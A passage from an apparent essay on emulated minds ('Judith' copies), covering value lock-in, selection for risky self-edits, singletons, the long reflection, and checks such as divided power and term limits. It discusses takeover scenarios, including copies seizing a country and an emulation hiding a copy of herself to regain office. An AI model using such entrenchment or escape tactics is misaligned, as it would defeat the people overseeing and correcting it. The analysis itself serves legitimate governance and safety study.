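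The company could copy several people instead of only Judith. Suppose it makes 100 copies each of ten people, with r = 0.9 between copies of the same person and no correlation between different people. The variance of the average falls to about 0.09v, a tenth of its value for 1,000 Judiths. The reduction is smaller if different people also drift together somewhat because they live through the same events. With a correlation of 0.3 between people, the variance is about 0.36v.

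High correlation isn't always bad, since a good argument that persuades one Judith will persuade the rest. But it makes the outcome more of a gamble, because a thousand hospitals all run by copies of Judith are likely to improve or get worse together. If a thousand different people ran them, some hospitals would probably improve while others got worse, and the worse ones could learn from the better ones.

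### Selection for risky edits

Values can also change across a whole population while each mind's values stay the same. Suppose one in 1,000 emulations of Judith has an edit that makes her a little more productive and a little less kind. If employers increase the number of edited emulations by 5% a week relative to the unedited ones, the edited ones will be half of the workforce after 142 weeks and 99% after about four and a half years. By then hardly anyone will employ the unedited Judiths, though each may have kept exactly the values she had at 45.

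Shulman thinks this pressure would be severe, because employers could keep making copies until wages barely covered the cost of running an emulation. At that point, a small gain in productivity lets a group expand enormously, and a group that falls slightly behind can be unable to pay for its hardware. Each group then has a strong reason to try risky edits.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two possible results of this process. In one, emulations hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, talking and eventually deciding, until the most successful systems are no longer conscious. In the other, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work, because those who spend time on friendship, music or jokes can't compete. Bostrom doesn't claim that either will happen, only that past progress gives no assurance that evolution will keep favouring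 what we care about. The post *ems evolve* (2017), whose author doesn't fear such an outcome, still says that Bostrom is cautious enough to be hard to disagree with.

Freezing every mind wouldn't solve the problem. Bostrom points out that even if people could prevent dangerous new variants, some existing people would already be willing to copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead. Their descendants would eventually dominate. He also suggests "safety pacts", in which trusted agents can reverse an emulation's edits, much as Bailey's Judge could. But an agent who often reversed edits would put the emulation at a disadvantage against rivals without a pact.

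A single country that banned risky edits would have the same difficulty. Bostrom argues that it would lose ground to countries that allowed them, and that leaders who foresaw this might relax the ban before losing any. He concludes that if evolution is leading to a terrible outcome, only a *singleton* could stop it, meaning a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton could tax the harmful ways of competing and subsidise lives worth living, without forbidding every new kind of mind.

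Shulman expects groups of like-minded copies to make a singleton easier to create. There could be enough copies to assign one to each of a country's other residents, and they could enforce a ban on dangerous experiments, a liberal constitution, or a permanent tyranny. He also considers a war in which one country can destroy another by striking first but would lose 90% of its own people in the retaliation. That would horrify people who cared about their own survival, but a group of copies might regard the loss as no worse than the deletions it carries out every day.

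Hanson doubts that uniform groups would come to dominate. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that successful species and organisations share values closely in small groups such as teams, but much less across a nation. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman expects from shared values. An emulation could even agree, before it is copied, that the copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay for its hardware.

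If Hanson is right, a takeover by copies of one person is less likely. But contracts and property rights alone don't stop a slightly less kind worker from underbidding Judith. To prevent that, someone would have to restrict the edits or the competition, and have enough power to enforce the restriction on everyone.

### Fixing some things to keep others open

MacAskill calls a version of this problem the *lock-in paradox*. He writes in *What We Owe the Future* (quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*) that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. For example, he would protect certain forms of free speech and use international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

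The argument depends on the claim that a world with no fixed rules won't stay open. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if a society has some constant chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance is 0.5% a year, the chance of this happening within 500 years is about 92%.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a government might achieve lock-in gradually, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure their position for another twenty, and then for another forty. Ten stages, each twice as long as the last, would cover more than 10,000 years. If each stage had an independent 90% chance of success, the leaders would get through all ten only about 35% of the time.

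Self-modification might also freeze an individual's values. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who edits himself to be certain of his faith whatever the evidence, and a party member who proves her loyalty by making it irrevocable. A reader commenting on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* objects that self-modification leads to instability. Both could be right about the same mind, because editing may move its values quickly in all directions until one edit happens to remove the wish to make any more. Leaving a powerful emulation free to edit itself could therefore end with its values frozen as they were when it made that edit.

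The most ambitious way to keep values open is the *long reflection*. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it as the second of three stages. Humanity first makes the risk of destroying itself very low, then takes time to work out what is worth doing, and only then does anything irreversible on a large scale, such as settling other stars. Suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a critique by Felix Stocker, quotes a description in which people might by then have better minds to help them with the task.

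Hanson calls the long reflection a "spectacularly bad idea" in *long reflection is crazy bad idea*. He argues that most irreversible change comes from many people making similar small choices, not from a few momentous decisions. Within a few decades, these choices add up to something too difficult to undo. Preventing that for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks such control would amount to a world government.

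He also thinks the arrangement could become permanent. People would get used to a static world of discussion and come to regard it as the right way to live. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could block that. Suppose 100 groups must all agree that the reflection is complete. If each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, they all agree 37% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, they all agree less than 1% of the time.

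The pause might not even produce good answers. *the long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that holding back material progress could damage people's rationality and their ability to make moral progress. That fits the evidence that people often change their values in response to new circumstances as well as to arguments. Keeping circumstances fixed to allow time for reflection might therefore remove much of what prompts people to rethink their values.

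Ord could reply that he would prefer the fewest binding international rules that can stop one or two countries from endangering everybody, rather than a world run from one centre. But rules that only prevent catastrophes might not stop the gradual changes Hanson describes. Tighter rules would need a stronger enforcer. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson writes that a power strong enough to promote a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, itself seems to risk locking values in. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition.

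He is right that the protector is a danger, but how much that matters depends on what would happen without it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody locks in terrible values without a protector, and a protector would cut that chance to 5%. The protector still raises the total risk if the chance that it locks in terrible values itself is above about 16%. Hanson would put the chance of lock-in without a protector low, because he doubts that any single AI or organisation will suddenly take over the world. MacAskill takes that possibility more seriously, although he too worries about concentrated power. Neither can point to a measurement of either the risk without a protector or the risk from the protector itself.

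If a frozen Judith were the protector and enforced only a rule that people may argue, vote and leave, her views on pigs would do little damage. But if she decided which arguments were good enough to end the reflection, she would probably reject the one about pigs.

### Limiting her power instead

Freezing Judith's values reduces the risk of corruption but makes any existing errors in them permanent, whereas limiting her power reduces the harm from both. If the company puts copies of her in one hospital in ten instead of all of them, both kinds of harm fall by nine-tenths. The total should fall further, because people can compare her hospitals with the others and notice problems sooner. The limit also reduces any good she does, which is a loss if she is better than the people who would replace her.

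One way to limit power is to divide it between people who can stop each other. In Shulman's inspection teams, for example, each side has its own member, who can alert the outside world if the others cheat. This can work even if nobody has perfect values, as long as the members are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time. Dividing power between a court, a parliament and a treasury would therefore bring little benefit if three copies of Judith ran them, because the copies would be likely to make the same mistakes.

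Some experimental evidence supports balancing power. In *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior*, people competed for power and then used it to divide money, and those whose power was more evenly balanced were more honest. The game had small stakes, so it is only weak evidence about governments. Dividing power can also give each holder a veto, and a system in which everyone must agree to any change can be as rigid as a freeze.

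Terms of office limit how long either kind of mistake lasts. In the table, a ruler without rivals goes uncorrected for 1,000 years. If she had to leave after ten, and her successor didn't share her faults, both kinds of harm would fall a hundredfold. A fresh copy of her would share those faults, so the successor would have to be a different person. The term should also be short in both calendar time and the emulation's own time, since an emulation running at a thousand times human speed experiences a thousand years in one calendar year, which is long enough to become a different person.

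Leaving office has its own risks. In the same experiment, people who had held power before were more willing to be dishonest to gain and keep it. An emulation who expected to lose office might hide a copy of herself or fill key posts with her supporters. Unlike a human president, who ages and dies, she could then wait centuries for a chance to return.

A third approach is to fix Judith's duties and leave her private values free. The legislature writes rules for hardship appeals, and she promises to apply them. She may come to care about pigs, give her pay to animal charities, campaign to change the rules and resign if she can't bear them. But she doesn't spend the hospital's money on pigs until the rules change. This resembles freezing her authority, except that the standard is a public document that other people can amend, instead of whatever Judith believed at 45. They can correct a mistake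 in it without editing a mind or persuading a stored one.

Fixed duties also limit corruption, though not completely. If the rules settle 90% of appeals and leave the rest to her judgment, a hardened Judith can refuse only the rest, though she can also apply the rules slowly and grudgingly. Stricter rules would leave her less room to do either, but they would also stop a kind administrator from helping a patient whose situation the legislature didn't foresee. The quality of the rules also depends on the people who write them, who may care as little about pigs as Judith does.

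Rivalry threatens all of these limits. A country that divides power, replaces its leaders and makes its emulations follow public rules may be slower than one that does none of this. Bostrom's argument implies that such limits would last only if every serious competitor accepted them or something prevented competitors from arising. But the singleton he has in mind could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers, so the power that restrains competition could itself be divided.

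None of the limits works if Judith both carries out the rules and controls the procedure for changing them, because she could then change her duties whenever she wanted. Other people therefore have to hold the power to amend the rules, and they have to hold it before she becomes a ruler without rivals. After that, they could get it only if she agreed.
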